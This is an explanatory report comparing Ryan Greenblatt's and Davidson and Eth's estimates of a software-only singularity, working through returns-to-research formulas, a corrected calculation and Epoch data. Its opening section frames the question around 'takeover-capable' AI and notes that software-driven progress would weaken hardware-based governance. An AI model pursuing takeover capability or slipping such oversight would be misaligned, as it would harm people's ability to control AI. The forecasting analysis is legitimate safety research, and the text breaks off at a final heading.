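# How likely is a software-only singularity? Ryan Greenblatt's estimate compared with Davidson and Eth's

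## The question and the quantity that decides it

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace while the amount of computing power stays the same. Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the prompts and tools built around a finished model. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI software research, known as full automation, any improvement they find also makes them better researchers. But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress accelerates only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

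In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought each estimated how likely a software-only singularity is. Davidson also published a longer analysis with Daniel Eth, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their definitions agree closely. Greenblatt's text, co-written with Alex Mallen, describes faster-than-exponential growth that comes solely from AI systems adding labour to software research, with compute (the computing power available for training models, running them and doing experiments) held fixed. Eth and Davidson call the same process a "software intelligence explosion" and use the acronym ASARA for systems capable of full automation.

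Assuming fixed compute isolates the question of whether software improvements alone could sustain acceleration. Nobody in the discussion expects compute to stay fixed, and Forethought notes that its probable growth makes an intelligence explosion more likely. Greenblatt also requires the process to raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software) more than 500 times above the existing trend. That is about nine doublings, or roughly five years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a brief burst would not qualify.

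### Fast progress, and the other loops

Progress can be very fast without accelerating. A developer with enough compute to train a frontier model can use the same machines to run a huge number of copies of it, so full automation would suddenly add a great deal of research labour. Forethought's ballpark estimate is that the efficiency of AI software, which it took to be doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. This speed-up could happen once and then fade. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats the initial speed-up and the later acceleration separately. It defines acceleration as each increment of capability, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then GPT-3 to GPT-4, arriving sooner than the last.

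Davidson and colleagues also separate the software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI could design better chips and one in which AI and robots could build more of them. In what they call a rough research note, they estimate the chance that each loop sustains acceleration by itself, setting aside any human decision to slow down, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Combining loops raises the chance to about 75% for software with chip technology and about 90% for all three. Someone who doubts a software-only singularity may therefore still expect an intelligence explosion that depends on improving chips or producing more of them.

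The difference matters because factories are slow to build and hard to hide. Progress driven by software alone would give the world less warning, and it would make the many proposals to govern AI by tracking hardware less effective.

### How the exchange began

Greenblatt's estimate came from a different question. In a LessWrong post, Greenblatt and Mallen asked whether a leading developer could build "takeover-capable" AI without first using AI to raise compute production more than ten times above its long-running trend. They counted an AI as takeover-capable if, with some reasonable coalition, it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding at a takeover, supposing that no other actor had powerful AI. A developer that needed the extra compute production would have to sell AI labour across the chip industry, and everyone would see how powerful its systems had become. Others would also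 gain leverage, including the Dutch government and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes chip-making machines.

Greenblatt and Mallen thought it about 75% likely that a developer could skip this step, given that AI systems which dominate top human experts arrive before 2040. They put the chance of it happening in practice at about 60%, which is lower because a developer may not take a feasible path. If the second figure carries the same condition as the first, a developer able to skip the expansion would do so about 80% of the time. They said they were reasonably likely to change both numbers on reflection, and the definition the numbers rely on is shaky. One commenter argued that a frontier company of the time might already meet it, because stipulating that nobody else has powerful AI makes it much easier to meet. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was problematic but thought the proposed replacements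 were worse.

Another reader challenged the estimate itself, arguing that AI had always progressed by scaling hardware, algorithms and spending together. Hardware production had always grown more slowly than algorithms improved, the reader said, so the historical trend already included that lag. The reader asked why runaway algorithmic progress should suddenly begin at the particular level of capability where takeover becomes possible. Greenblatt replied that he put the probability that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%, and he supported this with a calculation from historical growth rates.

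The 50% and the 75% are therefore probabilities of different events. Greenblatt and Mallen say that a software-only singularity is not necessary for takeover-capable AI without massive compute automation, and not clearly sufficient either, since it might be too slow. Without a singularity, ordinary progress might still be fast enough at the critical moment. A developer might buy many more of the chips that existing factories can make, or a single algorithmic advance might open up a new regime, as reasoning models seemed to in 2024. Automation might also give progress a one-time boost that is enough to reach the threshold without an explosive feedback loop. If the 50% and the 75% rest on the same condition, at least 25 percentage points of the larger figure must come from routes like these.

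The comments date from between late December 2024 and 26 March 2025, judging by what they cite. Greenblatt mentions DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model released in late December 2024. In one of two replies to Greenblatt, Davidson cites a forthcoming piece by Eth, and the Eth and Davidson report came out on 26 March 2025. Greenblatt's calculation borrows from Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff. Davidson had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Faster, Please!'s *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*.

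### Returns to research

Both analyses depend on one number, the returns to research (r). It measures how many times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Cumulative input is the total research done so far. Davidson and colleagues explain that technology builds on all the effort that has gone into a problem, so doubling the workforce does not immediately double the level of technology. Two hundred people working for a year supply twice the cumulative input of a hundred people. In Davidson's simplest definition, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Software improvements also make systems more capable, and Davidson counts each of these improvements by converting it into the gain in running efficiency that would be equally useful. Davidson calls the assumptions behind that conversion speculative.

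A toy model in the Forethought report shows why r has a critical value. In the model, AI systems do all the research, and progress comes in papers. The systems start by writing one paper a month, and they write twice as fast each time their efficiency doubles. The outcome depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | Papers per month | Papers needed if difficulty triples | Months taken | Papers needed if difficulty rises by half | Months taken |
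|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, each takes 50% longer than the one before, even though the systems keep getting faster. If each needs only one and a half times as many, each takes 75% as long as the one before. The times in months then form a shrinking series, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on, which sums to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8. The model therefore predicts infinitely many doublings within 8 months. No real system could do that, so the model must break down before then.

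The general rule follows in a few lines. Let S be the level of software and E the cumulative research effort. The definition of r amounts to saying that S is proportional to E^r. For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the automated workforce has become twice as productive. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the time a doubling takes relative to its predecessor:

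2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the capacity to do research has also doubled, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last and takes 35% longer. When r is 3, each doubling needs only 1.26 times as much research and takes 63% as long. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 if difficulty triples and about 1.7 if difficulty rises by half.

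When r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, but how much less depends on how far r is above 1. At r = 1.1, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in software, the next would still take about half as long as the first. At r = 3, it would take about 1% as long. Progress with r slightly above 1 is therefore accelerating, but it might look much like steady exponential growth for a good while.

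All of this assumes that a doubling of effort produces a fixed number of doublings of software as long as r holds steady. Forethought's theoretical argument for this is that researchers find the easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve software by some proportion. It also cites transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen along smooth curves of this shape for decades as cumulative production grew, although the input there is production rather than research. Eth and Davidson consider the evidence mostly indirect, and they name this assumption as one of the more plausible sources of an error that could overturn their analysis.

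### Why r must fall

r cannot stay above 1 forever. There is presumably a physical limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, however good its software, and at that limit more research achieves nothing, so r is zero. Before reaching zero, r must fall past 1, and from that point progress slows. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe any period of accelerating growth as one part of an s-curve. They give the example of human population, whose successive doublings from 400 million took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, a pattern that also cannot continue forever.

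A software-only singularity therefore depends on the value of r at the moment of full automation and on how far software can still improve before r drops below 1. Forethought sees no good reason to think that the limit lies just above the first systems capable of full automation. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but that doesn't suggest they are the most intelligent possible. Developers will also probably train those first systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. Timing also matters on this view, because the sooner full automation arrives, the less of the available improvement human researchers will have used up, and the more likely it is that r still exceeds 1.

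### Labour-only returns

Every attempt to estimate r from historical data faces a further difficulty. Labour and compute grew together in the past, whereas automated researchers in a software-only singularity would add only labour. Researchers use compute to run experiments, so some recent software progress came from having more compute. An analyst who compares software gains only with growth in the number of researchers wrongly attributes that progress to labour.

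Suppose that over some period the research workforce doubles, compute doubles, and software doubles 1.6 times. If the workforce gets all the credit, the returns to research are 1.6, high enough for progress to speed up under full automation. But if compute and labour contributed equally, doubling the workforce alone would have doubled software only 0.8 times, and progress under full automation would slow down. Ignoring compute's contribution would overstate the returns even more if compute had grown faster than the workforce, as it has in AI.

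The answer therefore depends on the labour-only returns, the value of r when research labour grows and compute does not. A software-only singularity requires this value to exceed 1. Davidson and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment for chips. They take r to be about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research, assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, and arrive at about 3 for thinking alone. Chip technology stays well above the threshold even after this reduction, but r for software starts much closer to 1, so a much smaller reduction would bring it below the threshold.

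Even after dividing the credit, the estimate of r may be too high. Forethought points out that each new scale of hardware has let researchers invent algorithms that work only at that scale, which gave them new easy discoveries every few years. With compute fixed, those discoveries would stop coming, and returns might diminish faster than in any historical series. To allow for constant hardware, Eth and Davidson cut their best guess for r from about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2, which puts the threshold inside the range. Greenblatt handles the problem by giving compute an explicit weight, the compute share p, which he sets at 0.4.

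## Greenblatt's calculation and its correction

Under the post by Greenblatt and Mallen, Greenblatt used the recent growth of AI research and its results to estimate the labour-only returns. He warned that the argument was "a bit sloppy" and might contain errors, and it did contain one. The corrected calculation puts these returns just below 1. They exceed 1 only with a further assumption about how much research labour better algorithms supply.

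### Three growth rates

Greenblatt estimated that algorithmic improvements of every kind together cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by 3–4x a year. He would previously have said 3x, but progress looked faster to him after DeepSeek v3 and the new reasoning models. He admitted that he was eyeballing the rate, and he used 3.5x in the calculation.

Greenblatt assumed compute growth of 4x a year, from higher spending and better chips combined. That figure is for the compute developers use to train models. He applied it to research compute as well, assuming the two have grown in proportion.

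Greenblatt made more adjustments to his estimate of labour growth. The number of people working on language model capabilities had roughly tripled each year, but he thought their average quality had fallen, so he counted only a doubling. He then applied a parallelisation penalty, because doubling the number of researchers achieves less than having the existing ones work twice as fast. Using an exponent of 0.7 from Davidson's takeoff model, he got 2^0.7, which is equivalent to the same staff working about 1.6 times faster each year.

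### Dividing the credit

Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted, and he used this guess to estimate how much compute and labour each contribute to progress. When asked about the source of the figure, he cited some polls, what he had heard from people and his own guesses. The questioner worried that such surveys make labour look too important, since most researchers work in the areas where labour matters most.

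The guess leads to a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research input = compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

The exponent on compute is the compute share, p. With p = 0.4, cutting compute to a tenth multiplies research input by 10^−0.4, a fall of about 2.5 times. Doubling compute alone raises research input by a factor of 1.32, doubling labour alone raises it by 1.52, and doubling both doubles it. In a Cobb-Douglas function these factors are the same at any level of either input, which is a strong assumption when labour might grow a thousandfold and compute not at all.

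The 0.6 comes from assuming that the exponents add up to 1, not from any separate evidence about labour. That assumption is reasonable when labour measures speed. If everyone in a laboratory thought twice as fast and had twice the compute, research would go roughly twice as fast.

### Why the first answer was wrong

Greenblatt asked whether doubling labour would more than double the rate of algorithmic progress. He first calculated that research input had grown by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3x, in a year. Algorithmic progress had been 3.5x, so he divided 3.5 by 2.3 and treated the result, 1.52, as a constant that converts research input into progress. Doubling labour would then multiply progress by 1.52 × 2^0.6, or about 2.3. That is more than 2, so he concluded that the best-guess numbers favoured a software-only singularity.

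But the constant depends on the length of the period, even when the trends are the same. Over two years, algorithms improve 12.25x and research input grows 5.3x, so the constant becomes 2.3 and doubling labour seems to multiply progress by 3.5. Over six months, doubling labour seems to multiply progress by only 1.9, below the threshold.

A commenter called Deep pointed out that the choice of a doubling was also arbitrary. With Greenblatt's one-year constant, doubling labour multiplies progress by 2.3, which passes his test, but tripling it multiplies progress by only 2.9, which fails. Greenblatt also reported that his answer would drop to 1.56 if having a tenth of the compute made researchers 3 times slower instead of 2.5, but his formula gives about 2.0.

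### The corrected formula

Deep replaced the yearly multiples with growth rates. Software is proportional to cumulative research input raised to the power r, so r, the returns to research, is software's growth rate divided by that of cumulative input. When research input grows at a steady exponential rate, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so yearly figures are enough to calculate r.

The growth rate, g, is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For research input, the Cobb-Douglas form makes it a weighted average of the rates for compute and labour:

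g(input) = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

Software's growth rate is ln 3.5, or about 1.25, so the returns to all research inputs together are 1.25 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.5. In a software-only singularity, however, only labour grows. One doubling of labour counts as 0.6 of a doubling of research input, so Deep multiplied by 0.6:

labour-only returns = 0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

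Measuring over two years instead of one doubles every logarithm and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the corrected calculation avoids the fault in Greenblatt's version. With returns of 0.9, each doubling of software would take about 8% longer than the last, so progress would slow gradually. If algorithms improve 4x a year, the returns are 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. At 3x they are 0.79, so Greenblatt's whole range of 3–4x gives returns below the threshold.

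Deep disclaimed any expertise, had worked through the problem with the AI model Claude, and at first made an arithmetic mistake that Greenblatt caught. Greenblatt accepted the correction and apologised for his own error. He said he was not confident that he could verify the new derivation, but he noticed that Deep had left something out.

### From better algorithms to more research labour

The 3.5x measures how much less compute a developer needs to train a model of given performance. The feedback loop depends on how much more research labour the developer can then get from the same machines. Deep's 0.9 is based on the assumption that the two are equal, so that a 2x algorithmic improvement also doubles research labour.

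Greenblatt had estimated the relationship in an appendix, starting from three ways in which a new model can supply more labour:

- It can be cheaper to run. Halving the cost allows twice as many copies, which the parallelisation penalty reduces to a gain of 2^0.7.
- It can be faster. If the hardware's total output stays the same, doubling the speed of each copy halves the number of copies. The gain is 2 × 0.5^0.7, or 2^0.3.
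- It can do better work with each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. This gain counts in full.

Greenblatt guessed that doubling algorithmic efficiency is about as hard as cutting running costs by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4. A cheaper model is also somewhat faster, because it has fewer layers to run one after another. He assumed that speed rises with the cube root of the cost reduction. Labour then grows as the cost reduction to the power of 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.25 gives exactly 1, a round result that he called a coincidence.

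This left out better work per token. Greenblatt raised the exponent to 1.1, since developers could put some of their effort into speed and quality where that was more productive. With 1.1, the corrected returns rise from 0.9 to 0.99. But the exponent is very uncertain. Greenblatt said he was "pretty confused" about the 1.25 and found anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. Without the adjustment for speed and quality, that range gives labour-only returns of about 0.4 to 1.4. He expected that if running costs proved hard to reduce, developers would work on quality instead, which would limit the loss in returns.

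One commenter thought Greenblatt was underrating quality, especially research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The commenter argued that the best human researchers may have ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains are almost the same. If such small differences in brains can produce such large differences in taste, AI systems could probably go far beyond the best humans. Greenblatt agreed that this might raise the exponent to around 1.3, which would bring the returns to about 1.2. He thought developers could train for taste by having AI systems predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which is hard to arrange for people.

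Davidson replied that Greenblatt had given far too little weight to the fact that more efficient training lets a developer train a more capable model with the same compute. Davidson estimated that one doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of research labour. Greenblatt adopted this figure when he accepted Deep's correction. It doubles software's growth rate in the formula, and so doubles the result from 0.9 to 1.8. At 1.8, each doubling of software takes about 73% as long as the one before.

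### Does the exponent of 2 fit the formula?

Davidson's two doublings measure parallel labour, equivalent to having four times as many researchers. Greenblatt's formula measures labour by speed, which is why he cut the yearly growth of the human workforce from 2x to 1.6x. Applying the same conversion to the AI workforce would make two doublings of parallel labour worth only 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 doublings of speed, and the labour-only returns would be 0.9 × 1.4, or about 1.3. This calculation is this report's own, and neither Greenblatt nor Davidson made the adjustment in their exchange.

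A value of 1.3 still implies acceleration, but much weaker acceleration, with each doubling taking about 87% as long as the last. The full penalty may also be too large. If one of the two doublings comes from running more copies and the other from each copy doing better work, the penalty should apply only to the first. The exponent is then 1.7 and the returns are about 1.5.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Davidson said he would now use an exponent of about 0.4 instead of 0.7, but stressed that there was little evidence. Greenblatt objected that 1,000 average researchers would then be worth no more than one of them working 16 times faster. He found 0.4 more believable for smaller changes, since it makes 1,000 researchers equal to 100 working 2.5 times faster, and his own median for such cases was about 0.55. The two may have meant different constants, because Davidson's may also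 have included the effect of limited compute.

Davidson expected a harsher penalty to make a singularity slightly more likely. It lowers the estimated past growth of human labour, so each unit of labour is credited with more progress, and he thought it would reduce AI labour less because AI systems also become faster. His expectation holds only if enough of the gain comes from something other than extra copies. If all of the gain is extra copies, a penalty of 0.55 lowers the labour-only returns to about 1.06, and 0.4 lowers them to about 0.83. If half of it is better work per copy, the returns stay near 1.5 at any of these values. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on AI systems becoming better researchers, not just more numerous.

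### How much the other inputs matter

The compute share affects the result twice, because a higher share attributes more of past progress to compute and also reduces what extra labour can achieve when compute is fixed. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would be 3 times slower rather than 2.5 times, the share rises from 0.4 to 0.48 and the labour-only returns fall from 0.9 to about 0.7, before any conversion to research labour. A survey could hardly be precise enough to distinguish those two slowdowns.

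Later measurements of algorithmic progress mostly point in the opposite direction. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores from 38 overlapping benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they compared models within three Llama families. The models in each family shared the same algorithms and data but differed in size, so the differences in capability showed the effect of compute alone. Frontier models had improved faster than their growing compute could explain. From the remaining improvement, they estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

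Using 6x instead of 3.5x and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the labour-only returns from 0.9 to about 1.3, even without Davidson's exponent. But the 6x figure is an average over three families, two of which imply 4x and 5x, while the third implies 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the 20x family but had no strong reason to exclude it. An alternative method, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gave about 9x.

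Other estimates are both above and below the sixfold figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5x, the same as Greenblatt's input, by comparing models' training compute with the length of the tasks they can complete. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Greenblatt said that progress had been over 3x a year and perhaps 4x or 5x. A review in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10x, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

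The table shows the labour-only returns for several inputs and three values of the exponent that converts algorithmic efficiency into research labour. The figures 0.90, 0.99 and 1.80 come from the exchange, and the rest are recalculated with the corrected formula.

| Inputs | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5x a year | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
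| Algorithms improve 4x a year | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.99 |
| Algorithms improve 6x a year | 1.29 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| 3.5x a year, but researchers 3 times slower with a tenth of the compute | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.44 |

With an exponent of 2, every row is well above the threshold of 1. With an exponent of 1.4, a slightly higher compute share is enough to bring the result back to 1.

Measured progress can be faster without research being more productive. Epoch AI's review points out that some algorithms save more compute the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. With such an algorithm, scaling up training can produce rapid measured progress even if nobody has discovered anything new. Greenblatt's formula counts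 compute as an input to research, but it has no term for this effect. Some of the 6x or 10x may therefore come from larger training runs, and that part would disappear if compute were fixed.

### From 50% to 60%

Greenblatt argued that the limits of efficiency are too distant to stop an acceleration before it reaches the 500-fold gain his definition requires. The human brain performs perhaps 10^14 operations a second. If AI were equally efficient, a single H100, a widely used AI chip, could run ten human equivalents, and existing chip production would support tens of millions of human equivalents.

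Greenblatt also thought the brain was probably far from optimal for research. It works within biological constraints, devotes much of its capacity to the senses, and can't learn from many experiences in parallel. For tasks such as coding, he guessed that AI systems could become between 100 and 10 million times more efficient than the brain, with 10,000 as a working figure. If the first fully automated researchers are about as efficient as the brain, a 500-fold gain is well within a limit of 10,000 but exceeds a limit of 100. If they start out less efficient, they have more room to improve.

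His later forecast requires even more room for algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he expected a median of four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AI systems match the top human experts at AI research. Because compute would not have time to grow as it normally does, he thought five years' worth of AI progress would require roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. At 3.5x a year, that is a gain of more than 20,000 times.

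After Davidson's comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate from 50% to "maybe" 60%. The larger effect of capability improvements pushed it up, while Davidson's point that r should fall as software approaches its limits pushed it down. Greenblatt suspected that most of that fall would come late, as he thought it had in semiconductors, but he wasn't confident.

Greenblatt gave the 60% as a judgement rather than calculating it from the formula. Deep suggested putting error bars on every input and computing a full distribution for the result. Greenblatt most wanted a study of language models that used AI companies' own figures for algorithmic improvement, headcount and experiment compute, though he doubted the companies would provide them.

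## Davidson and Eth's estimate, and where Greenblatt differs

Greenblatt estimated r from guesses about language models, while Eth and Davidson started from existing measurements of progress in older kinds of software. They relied most on image recognition, where r is about 1.4. Davidson also starts from that number in his reply to Greenblatt.

### Epoch's measurements

The 1.4 comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), an Epoch AI paper that covers five kinds of software.

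| Software | What researchers reduced | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Compute used in training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | Data used in training | 1.6 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Compute used in play | 0.8 |
| Satisfiability solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true | Running time | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimising under constraints | Running time | 1.1 |

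The best data are for chess. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time, and measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates the returns at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

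For each of the other four, Epoch had only an average rate of progress over several years. It combined this with a count of the people publishing in the field and a deliberately vague prior. The 5th to 95th percentile range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four estimates is above 1 by a statistically significant margin. The true uncertainty is wider, because a count of authors doesn't reflect changes in their average quality.

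Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson prefer the image recognition result, despite its thinner data, because image recognition uses deep learning, as current AI does, while the chess algorithms in the study do not. The central estimates for chess and image recognition fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Image recognition is not an exact match either. The 1.4 describes gains in training efficiency, whereas a feedback loop needs more research labour from the same machines. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency in training and in use have improved together, citing OpenAI's finding that the efficiency of image recognition systems doubled about every 16 months in training and every 15 months in use. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch, which suggested that r for language models is at least as high. *The software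 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* has since published estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates place a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges are wide and extend below 1.

Epoch itself did not think its data were strong evidence for a software-only singularity. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which suggests that software progress may depend on better hardware.

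### Allowances for what the data leave out

Eth and Davidson raise the estimate of r to account for two kinds of progress that the measurements miss. The first is post-training work, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, which multiplies the gains from better training. Anthropic informally estimated that this work was worth a 3x increase in training compute each year, compared with 2.8x for better algorithms. If the two rates are about equal, counting both doubles r. The second kind, new capabilities, might double r again. Applying both doublings in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

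They lower the estimate further, to 0.5–2, to account for fixed compute, using judgement rather than calculation. They expect a value near the bottom of that range if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if developers can make a lot of progress with prompting and tools.

In the main text, Davidson and Eth say only that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely". In a footnote, they put the probability at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays constant and people do not prevent the explosion. They were reluctant to publish the figure because they did not want readers to anchor on it.

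### Davidson's chain of adjustments

In the LessWrong thread, Davidson had already combined similar considerations into a single estimate.

| Step | Davidson's reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| New capabilities | Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
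| Experiment compute | Researchers could no longer run more experiments each year | 3 |
| Hardware scale | Researchers would have no new scales at which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Falling returns | Software will be closer to its limits by the time of full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, explain where the doubling for new capabilities comes from. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that such a model does about 1.2 doublings more work per unit of compute, while studies of human productivity suggest 2. The model also needs less compute to run than one trained the old way with twice the compute, which adds half a doubling. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5 doublings, and Davidson chose 2.

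The last step originally contained an error. Davidson assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r would fall evenly to zero over that distance, or by 0.17 per order of magnitude. He multiplied 0.17 by six to get a fall of about 1 by 2030, then reduced it to 0.5, with only the word "reason" in brackets as an explanation. He should have multiplied by three, because he assumed that software advances one order of magnitude every two years and the period was six years. Davidson and Houlden do multiply by three, which gives 0.5, so the final value of 1.2 is unchanged.

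Davidson put a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median, from a third of its value to three times its value. The distribution is log-uniform, meaning that the logarithm of r is uniformly distributed, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The probability that r exceeds 1 is therefore ln 3.6 ÷ ln 9, or about 58%.

### Why a lower estimate raised Greenblatt's

Davidson's estimate of 1.2 is well below Greenblatt's corrected 1.8, yet Davidson's reply made Greenblatt more confident. Greenblatt adopted Davidson's increase for capabilities, which nearly doubles his own result and which he called the biggest difference between them. He did not adopt all of Davidson's reductions because he thought several were unnecessary for language models, although he did not say which.

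### Vision data and language-model guesses

Greenblatt also said that he started from a higher r because language models seemed to be improving faster. He accepted that his numbers were less certain than those for vision, where researchers can measure progress on benchmarks with known training costs. For language models, he did not know how many people the companies employed or what their training runs cost. But he thought this uncertainty might matter less than the risk that vision results may not carry over to language models.

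Greenblatt's higher starting point depends on how he counts researchers. He puts yearly growth at 3.5x for algorithmic efficiency and 2x for the workforce, which gives ln 3.5 ÷ ln 2, or 1.8 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of researchers, compared with 1.4 for vision. But his 2x is discounted for falling researcher quality, while Epoch's count of authors is not. With his undiscounted figure of 3x, the ratio is only 1.1.

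Greenblatt also gives compute much more credit for past progress than Davidson does. In Greenblatt's formula, compute accounts for about two thirds of the growth in research input, so counting labour alone cuts the returns by about two thirds. The matching step in Davidson's chain, from 4 to 3, cuts them by only a quarter. If Davidson had cut them by two thirds, his chain would have ended at about 0.5.

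Davidson makes a smaller reduction because he thinks the most useful experiments are nearly as large as a frontier training run. Those runs have grown as fast as compute has, so developers can't run more of these experiments than before. If only these experiments mattered, the useful compute in Greenblatt's formula would not have grown, and his labour-only returns would rise from 0.9 to 2.7, before conversion to research labour. Davidson allowed that small experiments may stay useful as frontier models grow. If useful compute has doubled each year, those returns are 1.3.

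### The parallelisation penalty

Greenblatt's 0.55 and Davidson's 0.4 may differ partly because Davidson's figure also included the effect of limited compute. Davidson and Houlden later separated the two effects, using 0.6 for the penalty and 0.5 for the weight of labour in research, which multiply to 0.3. Greenblatt uses 0.55 for the penalty and 0.6 for the weight of labour, which multiply to 0.33, so the two sides are close on both numbers. Davidson's earlier 0.4 lies between Davidson and Houlden's penalty of 0.6 and their combined figure of 0.3.

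Historical data can hardly determine the penalty's exact value. When research effort and technology grow together at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate r but not the penalty. *Estimating Idea Production* illustrates the problem with 67 years of figures on American productivity and research. The two series are so closely correlated that they provide only about three independent observations for separating the penalty from the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

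For a given r, the combined figure affects how sharply progress accelerates but not whether it accelerates. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At Davidson's median of r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the simpler model without the 0.3. That acceleration would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

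### New hardware scales

Davidson's largest reduction, from 3 to 1.7, comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch fitted a statistical model to systems of many sizes and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. Davidson took the gap as a sign of how much researchers had gained from easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, so he multiplied r by 9/16.

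That relies heavily on one comparison between two studies that differ in method and in the years they cover, and *Estimating Idea Production* finds neither method fully satisfactory. A fixed level of performance also differs from a fixed amount of hardware, because the hardware needed to reach that level shrinks over time. Davidson and Houlden note that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster, which would make the reduction too large.

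Davidson's final median for r would be 2.1 without this step and with the last one scaled in proportion. With the same threefold range around that median, the chance that r exceeds 1 would be about 84% instead of 58%.

The step matters just as much to Greenblatt's result. Multiplying his 1.8 by 9/16 gives about 1.0, which is roughly the threshold. If the parallelisation penalty applies to AI workers too, the labour-only returns are 1.3, and the same multiplication lowers them to about 0.7. However, applying the full reduction may count some of the effect twice, because Greenblatt already attributes most past progress to compute in his formula.

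### When returns fall

Davidson models r as falling steadily, while Greenblatt, drawing on the example of semiconductors, expected it to fall mostly near the limit. Davidson replied that semiconductors are hard to learn from because nobody knows how far they are from their limits. But he guessed that Greenblatt was right if the relevant limit is Landauer's, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information.

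If r does not fall before full automation, Davidson's calculation gives an r of 1.7. With the same threefold range, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 74%.

### Two different events

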